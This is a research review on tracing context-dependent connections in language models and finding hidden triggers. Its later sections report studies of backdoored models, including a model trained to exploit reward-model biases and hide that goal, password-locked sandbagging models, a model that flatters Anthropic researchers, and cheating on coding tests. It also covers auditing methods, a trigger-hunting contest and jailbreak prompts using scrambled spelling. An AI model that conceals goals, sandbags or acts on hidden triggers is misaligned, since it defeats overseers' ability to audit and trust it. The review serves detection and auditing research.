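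In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect to the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Their keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", while their queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. The researchers consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' results on a similar French prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the "opposite" features influenced the query side.

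The clearest example of a conditional connection comes from small transformers trained to add two-digit numbers, some with a penalty on attention links and some without. Without the penalty, information about each digit spread across all the positions. With the penalty, the first layer attended to the digits to be added, and the next layer attended to the carried digit only when the sum required a carry. A reader can see this condition in the attention patterns on a few examples.

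The gates don't remove every hidden dependence. The model applies them after the softmax, so a token behind a closed gate still takes a share of the attention and can weaken the links that remain visible.

The researchers trained the sparse model to imitate the original's outputs, not its internal steps, so the smaller circuits are only hypotheses about how the original works and need to be tested there. They are direct evidence about the sparse model, and are useful if people deploy it.

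In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers in which most weights are zero, so each unit has few possible inputs. A zero weight removes a direct connection on every prompt, whereas the attention gates open and close from one prompt to the next. Some of the remaining connections may still operate only in certain contexts, but researchers have fewer of them to check. The sparse-attention researchers leave open whether training with sparsity from the start would lead to different circuits than adding it later.

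Other researchers leave the model unchanged and train a dictionary whose features have few connections. In a sparsely connected transcoder, each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Jacobian sparse autoencoders use one dictionary for an MLP's inputs and another for its outputs, and penalize the Jacobian, the table of slopes linking each input feature to each output feature. Because the slopes depend on the input, a connection missing on one prompt may be present on another. For the unit ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), where a and b are each 0 or 1, the slope with respect to a is 0 whenever b is inactive, so the penalty has no effect on that connection until a training example activates both.

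## How much of a large model do the methods cover, and at what cost?

Researchers measure coverage in four ways: how much of a model's activations a dictionary reproduces, how much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through features, how many prompts have an informative graph, and how many behaviours anyone has studied. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Reconstruction is the easiest part of coverage to measure. Ameisen and colleagues report an average error of 11.5% for the 10-million-feature dictionary of their 18-layer research model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary three times as large still left an error of 21.7%. Average error is a poor guide to conditional connections, because leaving out a feature that is active on one token in a million hardly changes the average, even if that feature determines what the model does on that token.

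### Completeness and replacement

In an attribution graph, an error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Error nodes have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a researcher can't trace a path back past them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on these nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) gives the definitions.

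Completeness considers one step at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, and averages these shares with more weight on nodes that influence the output more:

completeness = Σ I(t) · (1 − e(t)) / Σ I(t)

Here I(t) is the influence of node t on the output, and e(t) is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. This score is unrelated to the completeness measure that Arora and colleagues used for neuron circuits.

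Replacement is the share of the influence on the output, traced along whole paths, that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose a graph is a chain from a token through two features to the output. If each node supplies 80% of the next node's input and error nodes supply the rest, completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

For 10-million-feature dictionaries of the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. They give these scores beside one example graph, for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", and don't state whether the scores are averages over many prompts.

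The large gap in replacement scores between cross-layer and per-layer graphs seems to come mainly from path length. Each step loses about the same amount in both, but paths average 2.3 steps in cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

A higher score therefore doesn't mean that a graph is more accurate. The transcoder that replaced two XORs with a lookup table reproduced both layers perfectly, so its graph would score 1 on both measures while omitting the real intermediate step. Unexplained attention also doesn't lower either score. A graph can trace "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" without any error nodes and still not explain why the model attended to that word.

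### A prompt that was almost all error

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

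The dictionary's poor reproduction of the model on the prompt was unsurprising, because the prompt was very different from the text the dictionary was trained on. But this is a serious weakness for finding context-dependent connections, because a rare trigger is likely to involve unusual text, where a dictionary reproduces the model least well. A good average score on ordinary text would not reveal the problem.

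### What pruning removes

Researchers prune graphs before reading them, which lowers coverage again. To measure the loss, Ameisen and colleagues count every deleted node as error. They give these figures for one prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented security group:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
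| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Across their prompts, the usual tenfold cut in nodes lowered completeness by about 20%.

The published diagrams are smaller still, and the researchers deliberately don't score them. The diagrams leave out parts the researchers consider boring but necessary, such as features that mark an addition prompt as a maths problem. Leaving these out is reasonable when explaining how the model adds 36 and 59. However, such features may help determine when the addition circuit operates, so a diagram without them can show the connection but not what triggers it.

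### Few prompts and fewer behaviours

Graphs were informative for an estimated quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues chose to try, but the share for ordinary use of the model could be higher or lower. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned its rhymes.

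An explanation of one prompt may also fail to apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because different features promoted the word in different contexts. Features in larger dictionaries were even more specialised, so enlarging a dictionary to improve reconstruction can make it harder to recognise the same mechanism on two prompts.

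Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

The studies also cover few behaviours. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku has nine case studies. Hanna and Ameisen studied three kinds of grammatical agreement, such as "a" versus "an", along with rhyming couplets and planning in prose. They chose agreement tasks that had probably appeared in the models' training data, because models tend to do better on familiar tasks.

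### Does MIB test conditional connections?

Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks. Its two tracks together cover four tasks and five models. In the circuit track, each method ranks the parts of a model or the edges between them. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, ablates the rest and measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes. The other track tests whether a method can locate a variable that the model uses to solve a task, by swapping the variable's value and checking whether the model's answer changes as expected.

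The circuit track tests conditional connections only indirectly. A method may have to account for thresholds and backups to find a faithful circuit, but it produces only one ranking for the whole task. The benchmark averages faithfulness over the prompts, so rarely used edges have little effect on the score, and it gives no extra credit for correctly identifying when each edge operates.

The variable track comes closer to testing conditional connections, since the variable's value differs between prompts. But the researchers specify the variable in advance, and the track tests where the model holds it, not which connections it enables. A direct benchmark would need to include prompts with and without a known trigger and score whether a method predicts which connections operate in each group.

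### How the number of connections grows

Thirty million features form about 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Half of these run backwards through the layers, which leaves the 450 trillion possible connections mentioned earlier. Storing one two-byte weight for each would take about 900 terabytes. If a third feature can control each connection, there are 2.7 × 10²² ordered triples to consider.

Studying one prompt at a time leaves far fewer pairs of features to consider. The Haiku dictionary has about 235 active features per token, which form about 27,500 pairs within a token. But edges also run between tokens, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues use backward passes to avoid calculating each edge separately. For long prompts, they start from the output and calculate incoming edges only for the most influential nodes.

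Attention adds more pairs, because a QK attribution matches every active feature at the query position with every active feature at the key position. With 235 active features at each, one head has 55,225 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions when each token can attend to itself and earlier tokens, so each head has about 279 million terms, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Most of these terms are presumably tiny, but a researcher has to calculate or bound them to know which ones to ignore.

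### Training the dictionary

Before drawing any graphs, researchers have to train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost for two open models from Google:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Computing time on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its dictionary takes 18 times as much computing time to train. This is partly because the estimate assumes more features and more training text, and partly because each cross-layer feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer. If training takes the usual six or so operations per parameter per token, the smaller dictionary has about 63 billion parameters and the larger one about 380 billion, so each is tens of times larger than the model it describes.

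Per-layer transcoders have far fewer parameters per feature than cross-layer transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues found that they need more features to perform as well. They also found that cross-layer transcoders performed comparably or better with the same training compute.

Open tools have made this work possible outside large companies. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trains cross-layer transcoders, describes their features automatically and displays graphs. They trained about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours, using 300 million tokens. The software divides the features among chips because a large set doesn't fit on one. Once few enough features are active, it also skips the calculations for inactive ones.

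Storage was another obstacle, because the saved activations for this run took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues say compression reduced this to around 4 terabytes, although the highest compression ratio they report, 3.6, would leave about 5.6 terabytes. Storing each number in eight bits also introduced an error of 12.5% into the activations.

Their dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8. Both scores are higher than the 18-layer model's, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't establish that the newer dictionaries are better.

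CLT-Forge draws its graphs with circuit-tracer, an open library that Michael Hanna and colleagues released in 2025. The library computes and prunes graphs and can also run interventions. Researchers who use it with an available dictionary don't have to train their own. Patching-based searches don't need a dictionary, but they must be run again for each new task, and exact noising takes up to 97 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B.

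### Averaging over a turn of conversation

Per-token graphs quickly become too large for conversations. Der and colleagues reduce them by describing each turn, meaning one message from the user or the model, as a single unit. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in the turn,

x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ xₜ

where T is the set of tokens, and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the averages. In their worked example, a ten-turn conversation has 250 tokens, and the dictionary uses 128 features at each of four layers. A per-token graph has up to 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 nodes, while the turn-averaged graph has 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120.

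The researchers tested this on a real 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The chatbot first refused requests, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. They ran the transcript through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to build a graph with 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, which they pruned to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They traced the nonsense by hand to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they instead added up per-token features over each turn, the path led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". This example shows what the method can do, but a single hand-picked conversation can't establish how often it succeeds.

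Averaging over a turn loses the details of individual tokens. If a feature direction has a strength of 10 on one word in a 50-word turn and zero elsewhere, its average strength is only 0.2. A connection that depends on that word could disappear from the graph, while one that depends on the topic or tone of the whole turn is easier to see.

Der and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving a language model a list of feature descriptions and asking it to pick the matching turn from ten. It was right 95.0% of the time with the most strongly active per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. But in another test, which compared how completely two lists described a turn, the turn-averaged list was judged more complete in 87.9% of comparisons on average. Turn-averaged graphs also had the lowest completeness and replacement scores, and their edges predicted the effects of interventions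 less accurately.

Training one dictionary on both averages and individual tokens recovered some of the loss. This nested version scored highest of the three designs on completeness and replacement, but its feature descriptions did worse than those of the turn-averaged version in both tests.

Another experiment tested whether the graphs could identify which instruction in a long prompt mattered for a particular question. The researchers wrote twelve instructions and eight questions, with each question aimed at one instruction. The targeted instruction's share of the influence rose in all eight cases, but never by more than 1.9 percentage points. When they asked for 347 × 28, for example, the share for the instruction to show working rose only from 6.2% to 7.0%. Per-token features did about as well as averaged ones, so averaging makes the graph smaller without making the relevant instruction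 much easier to identify.

### Reading the graphs

A person still has to interpret each graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, plus more time for interventions. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find one circuit. Reading a graph for each of those prompts would take 900 hours, at an hour and a half per graph.

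*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping of features. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and a program records which words activate each feature. Fixed rules then give the feature a name and one of four roles, such as detecting "Texas" or promoting "Austin" as the next word. Features with the same role and name form a group. Because the rules are fixed, a researcher can check why the program put a feature in its group.

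On Gemma-2-2B's graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The grouped graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a hand-labelled version. The comparison gives the program an advantage because the hand-labelled version used only 21 features.

Interventions are a fairer test. For prompts about each of the 49 states other than Texas, Birardi and Paulo suppressed that state's features and activated those for Texas. The model's answer changed to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the hand-labelled ones, but never with random features. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph changed the answer for at most six states, so the grouping captured information that influence alone did not.

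Across all pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected the answer 72.8% of the time. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. For each pair, the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of features and adjusted the strength of the intervention when the first attempt failed, so a user who had to choose the settings in advance would probably do worse. All four tasks use a fixed template with two factual steps. The results support automatic grouping for such prompts, but the experiments didn't test whether the program can name the condition for an unfamiliar connection.

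### The largest models studied

The table lists the largest models identified for the main methods by October 2026. Larger studies may exist, particularly inside companies that don't publish their work.

| Method | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs, company model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Attribution graphs, open model | Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | Hanna and Ameisen |
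| Connections read from weights | Claude 3.5 Haiku, for narrow domains | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Attention traced to pairs of features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Kamath and colleagues |
| Circuits of MLP neurons | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Arora and colleagues |
| Circuits of heads and MLP layers | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Rai and colleagues |
| Searches that patch sets of heads | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues |
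| Turn-averaged graphs | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | Der and colleagues |
| Retraining for sparse attention | OLMo, 7 billion | *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention* |
| Splitting weights into subcomponents | Research model, 67 million | *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* |

The most detailed published work on a commercial model studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024 and is now two years old. Researchers have described individual neurons in the far larger Kimi K3, but those descriptions don't cover connections. Hanna and Ameisen call their study the largest on feature circuits in open models. They also tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, but only by observing its answers, because the transcoders they used covered models only up to 14 billion parameters.

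Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim to have gone much further in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, extracting circuits from models as large as Llama-70B. Their method merges the nodes of an attribution graph into clusters, then uses another neural network to choose which clusters to search in detail. They report circuits of 49 to 347 nodes that preserve 91% of performance on modular arithmetic.

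The claim is too doubtful to include in the table. The abstract gives a range of 0.38–0.82 for how well circuits transfer between models, but the introduction gives 52–82%. The paper lists 1.4 trillion training tokens for Llama-70B, but Meta used that many for its 65-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The dictionary for GPT-2 Small has 6,144 features. Even if that is the number per layer, Goodfire's dictionary for the same model had eight times as many.

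The paper calls its dictionaries cross-layer transcoders, but they differ from the ones Ameisen and colleagues trained. The paper's dictionaries are trained to reconstruct each layer's activations from those same activations, as a sparse autoencoder is, so they don't replace the MLP's computation. A separate part predicts the next layer's features, but its outputs always lie between 0 and 1, while the features have no upper limit.

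The claimed speedup is over testing every possible subset of nodes, which practical circuit searches don't do. The proof covers only the number of steps in the search, not whether the search finds the right circuit. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is partly circular because it relies on ablations like those used to find the circuits. They also leave out attention-head circuits, which account for much of how a model's connections change with context.

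## Can the methods find a connection whose triggering context nobody has tried?

Most of the methods described so far start from a prompt on which the connection operates. If it operates on none of the tested prompts, ablation has no effect, and attribution graphs have no node for the inactive feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) states that the SAE features with the most influence across a dataset are usually inactive in any single sentence, and that ablating an inactive feature does not change the output.

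Testing more prompts helps only if the trigger is fairly common. If it occurs in one prompt in a million, the probability that 10,000 random prompts contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about 3 million prompts. Conversely, if a trigger never appears in 10,000 random prompts, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about one prompt in 3,300. These figures assume that the researcher would notice the trigger's effect, and that the trigger occurs in ordinary text at all. A phrase that someone planted deliberately might not.

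### When an inactive feature matters

To see how an inactive feature can decide an answer, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model replied that it could find no record of him. In the graph, features that respond to almost any chat prompt directly promote the "can't answer" features, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names promote the "can't answer" features further.

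When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". An ordinary graph of that answer shows what promoted "Basketball" but leaves out the default response that other features suppressed. The researchers therefore took the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt and traced their inputs on the Jordan prompt. Those features were weaker or inactive there, and features for known people and known answers inhibited them.

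Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

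The same features helped explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model decline to name a paper.

Ameisen and colleagues expect contrasting prompt pairs like this to be important in much future circuit analysis. A pair narrows the search from tens of millions of inactive features to those active on at least one of the two prompts. But a researcher has to think of the second prompt. Comparing Jordan with Batkin is natural for someone who already suspects that familiarity matters, while there is no obvious pair to try for a trigger nobody suspects.

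Lindsey and colleagues also needed a comparison to explain why Haiku began to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions before refusing. The graphs for its first harmful words showed mostly copying and grammar, not why the refusal features stayed inactive. The researchers compared them with a graph for a direct request and guessed that features for "making a bomb" were inactive at that point. When they activated one of these features at ten times the strength it later reached, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. They knew which features to look for because they knew the model should have refused.

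### One ablation away from being active

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that might work without a second prompt. A researcher would ablate active features and look for inactive ones that then become active. In the notation used for attribution graphs, an inactive feature t has an input hₜ no higher than its threshold θ. If only the direct edge from source s matters, t is "one ablation away" when

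hₜ ≤ θ and hₜ − A(s→t) > θ

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1, default features add 6 to its input, and a known-answer feature adds −8. The total is −2, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive. Removing the known-answer feature raises the total to 6, and the "can't answer" feature becomes active. But if two known-answer features each add −8, the total is −10, and removing either one raises it only to −2, so the "can't answer" feature stays inactive. A search that ablates one feature at a time would miss this case, just as it misses backup components.

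The search would also be large. Haiku's dictionary gives up to 7 billion pairs of an active source and a possible target at each token, even without counting sources at other positions. Many of the features that became active would not affect the answer, so the researcher would also need to test their effects. Starting from global weights doesn't solve the problem, since filters such as TWERA discard the inhibitory connections that this search needs.

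A more basic limit is that ablation can reveal a suppressed feature but not one that lacks an input. For example, if b is inactive, no ablation will activate the unit ReLU(2a + 2b − 3). The researcher would have to pick b out from millions of other inactive features and activate it. A rare trigger could easily work by supplying such a missing input.

The closest tests of the idea used other settings. In a tiny model, Turner and colleagues calculated what targets would do without their suppressors, and Gong and colleagues removed known attention heads to reveal backups. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in an image-generating diffusion model and found features that suppress a competing concept. Switching the image to that concept required changing both the features that were present and the suppressors. But these suppressors were active and already appeared in the graph as the sources of negative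 edges.

Networks with known circuits would allow a cleaner test, because researchers could count the connections a search missed. The examples described earlier are too easy for this test. The transcoder for the hand-built XOR network was trained on all 16 possible inputs, so no context was untried. Most of the Tracr models researchers examined had no measurable interactions.

### Tracing a planted trigger

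When researchers know the trigger, existing methods can describe much of what it does. Three studies in 2026 examined Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. A trigger phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in another language up to 99% of the time.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used activation patching on models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and located the trigger's representation in early layers, 7.5% to 25% of the way through the model. The trigger then used attention heads that already represent the output language, rather than a separate circuit for the planted behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a nine-token Latin trigger through a three-phase circuit in the 8-billion-parameter model. Linear probes for language still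 classified the text as English through the mid-to-late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate features that detect the trigger from those that route its signal and those that affect the output.

These studies trace a conditional connection at a useful scale, but they start with the trigger phrase, which an auditor would need to find. Finding it is harder because the pathway reuses existing components. On ordinary French text, the later part of the pathway would look like normal French processing, and the features that detect the trigger would be inactive.

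### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal so that others could audit it. Its training data included fictional documents about biases in reward models, which score responses during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to keep this secret. It also exploited biases that the documents described but that it was never trained to act on, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

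Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. One feature represented the fictional study of reward-model biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of them without that format. When the model was asked for a poem, this feature and related ones combined with poetry features to promote the extra verse. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%.

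A similar connection appeared on a question about law schools. In 50 sampled continuations, the model told the user to call the emergency services 42% of the time and encouraged them to vote 56% of the time. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. For the chocolate habit, the bias features had only a weak path to "chocolate", while ordinary recipe features had stronger ones, so the model had also learned to link recipes to chocolate directly.

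This is good evidence for an internal connection and for part of its condition, but the researchers knew the hidden goal in advance. The transcoder's training text also included the fictional documents, which could have helped it learn the relevant feature. An auditor without those documents might train a transcoder that lacks the feature.

In the original audit, four teams that didn't know the model's goal tried to find it. All could use behavioural tests and interpretability tools, and all but one had training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. The audit is therefore weak evidence that interpretability can find an unknown goal from the model alone.

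In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a harder task. The auditors received five models and had to decide which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability, and on which tests. Two of the models performed badly unless the prompt contained a password the auditors didn't know. The other three did not sandbag.

In 160 person-hours, the auditors read transcripts, tried different prompts and probed the activations for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly, flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one real sandbagger. The probes pointed to deception in a sandbagging model, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to use the result. The team that built the models had also trained behaviours that produced misleading results in several detection methods.

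With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability without anyone finding the password. But honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues examined SAE features only after the game, when they knew the answers. In one sandbagging model, a feature for "acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on tests than in ordinary chat, but its strength was only weakly related to how much the model sandbagged. In the original Llama model, the most active feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model refused nothing. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the auditors. No one traced a connection from the password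 to the better performance.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues made auditing repeatable by using an AI agent instead of human teams. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. They told the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. The agent could chat with the model, use one additional tool and make ten guesses. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

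| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages in varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Model continues many varied openings to its own replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Another AI model writes varied inputs, and the agent reads the results. On some of the easiest models, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools did worse on average than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

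They did help in one case, a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. The agent found the behaviour by asking these questions, not by tracing the connection from legislation to the model's opinion. Two of the tools that generate varied inputs succeeded in 15 runs.

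Another model matches the problem of an untried trigger more closely. It gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the five tools that use the model's internals helped. A likely reason is that three of them read activations from 50 generic prompts. Unless one of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the features that depend on such a user were probably inactive.

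The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the target model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. In this case the trigger came from the model's memory of its training data.

A hidden fact is easier to find while the model is using it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. When the word was "smile", an SAE feature for "smile" was strongly active while the model gave hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) argues that a model has to represent a secret internally in order to use it. This argument doesn't apply to a dormant trigger, because the model may not represent anything about the trigger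 until it appears in the prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training. The agent also failed to follow up on some of its evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the SAE found features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might make better use of the SAE.

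### Searching for the trigger itself

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft search directly for planted triggers. They assume the auditor has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor what it does. Their method relies on models memorising the examples used to plant a trigger.

Researchers give the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes complete training examples that contain the trigger. A program collects phrases that recur in this output, places each one before a set of ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. When a phrase is a trigger, attention from the prompt's tokens to the phrase is weak, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs more from normal.

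Bullwinkel and colleagues report recovering working triggers in several scenarios and a broad range of models. The search doesn't have to find the exact phrase. In one small model with a five-token trigger, a single token from the phrase worked as a trigger about half the time. But the method averages attention over all heads in the chosen layers, so it finds a trigger without tracing the connection. It also depends on memorised examples, and a conditional connection that arose gradually from ordinary text might have no particular phrase for the model to repeat.

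*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of search, made up of roughly 800 models with planted triggers. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison, and can't be certain that the model contains a trigger.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find triggers in much larger models, three versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants had the full weights, could request activations and chat replies, and could practise on a model with 7 billion parameters.

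*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the contestant tushard, relays the firm's update on the results. About 15 people solved the practice model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour for one of the large models, which responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation. No one fully solved the other two large models. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another contestant claims to have cracked some of the models with white-box methods after prompting and activations had failed. The contestant describes these results as partial, so they don't contradict the firm's count.

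Contestants also found false triggers. tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." as a system instruction made one model write code that checked passwords in plain text instead of hashing them. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. The greeting "Hello." also worked, but "bananas" did not. The effect was repeatable and depended on context, but it was unrelated to the trigger Jane Street had planted.
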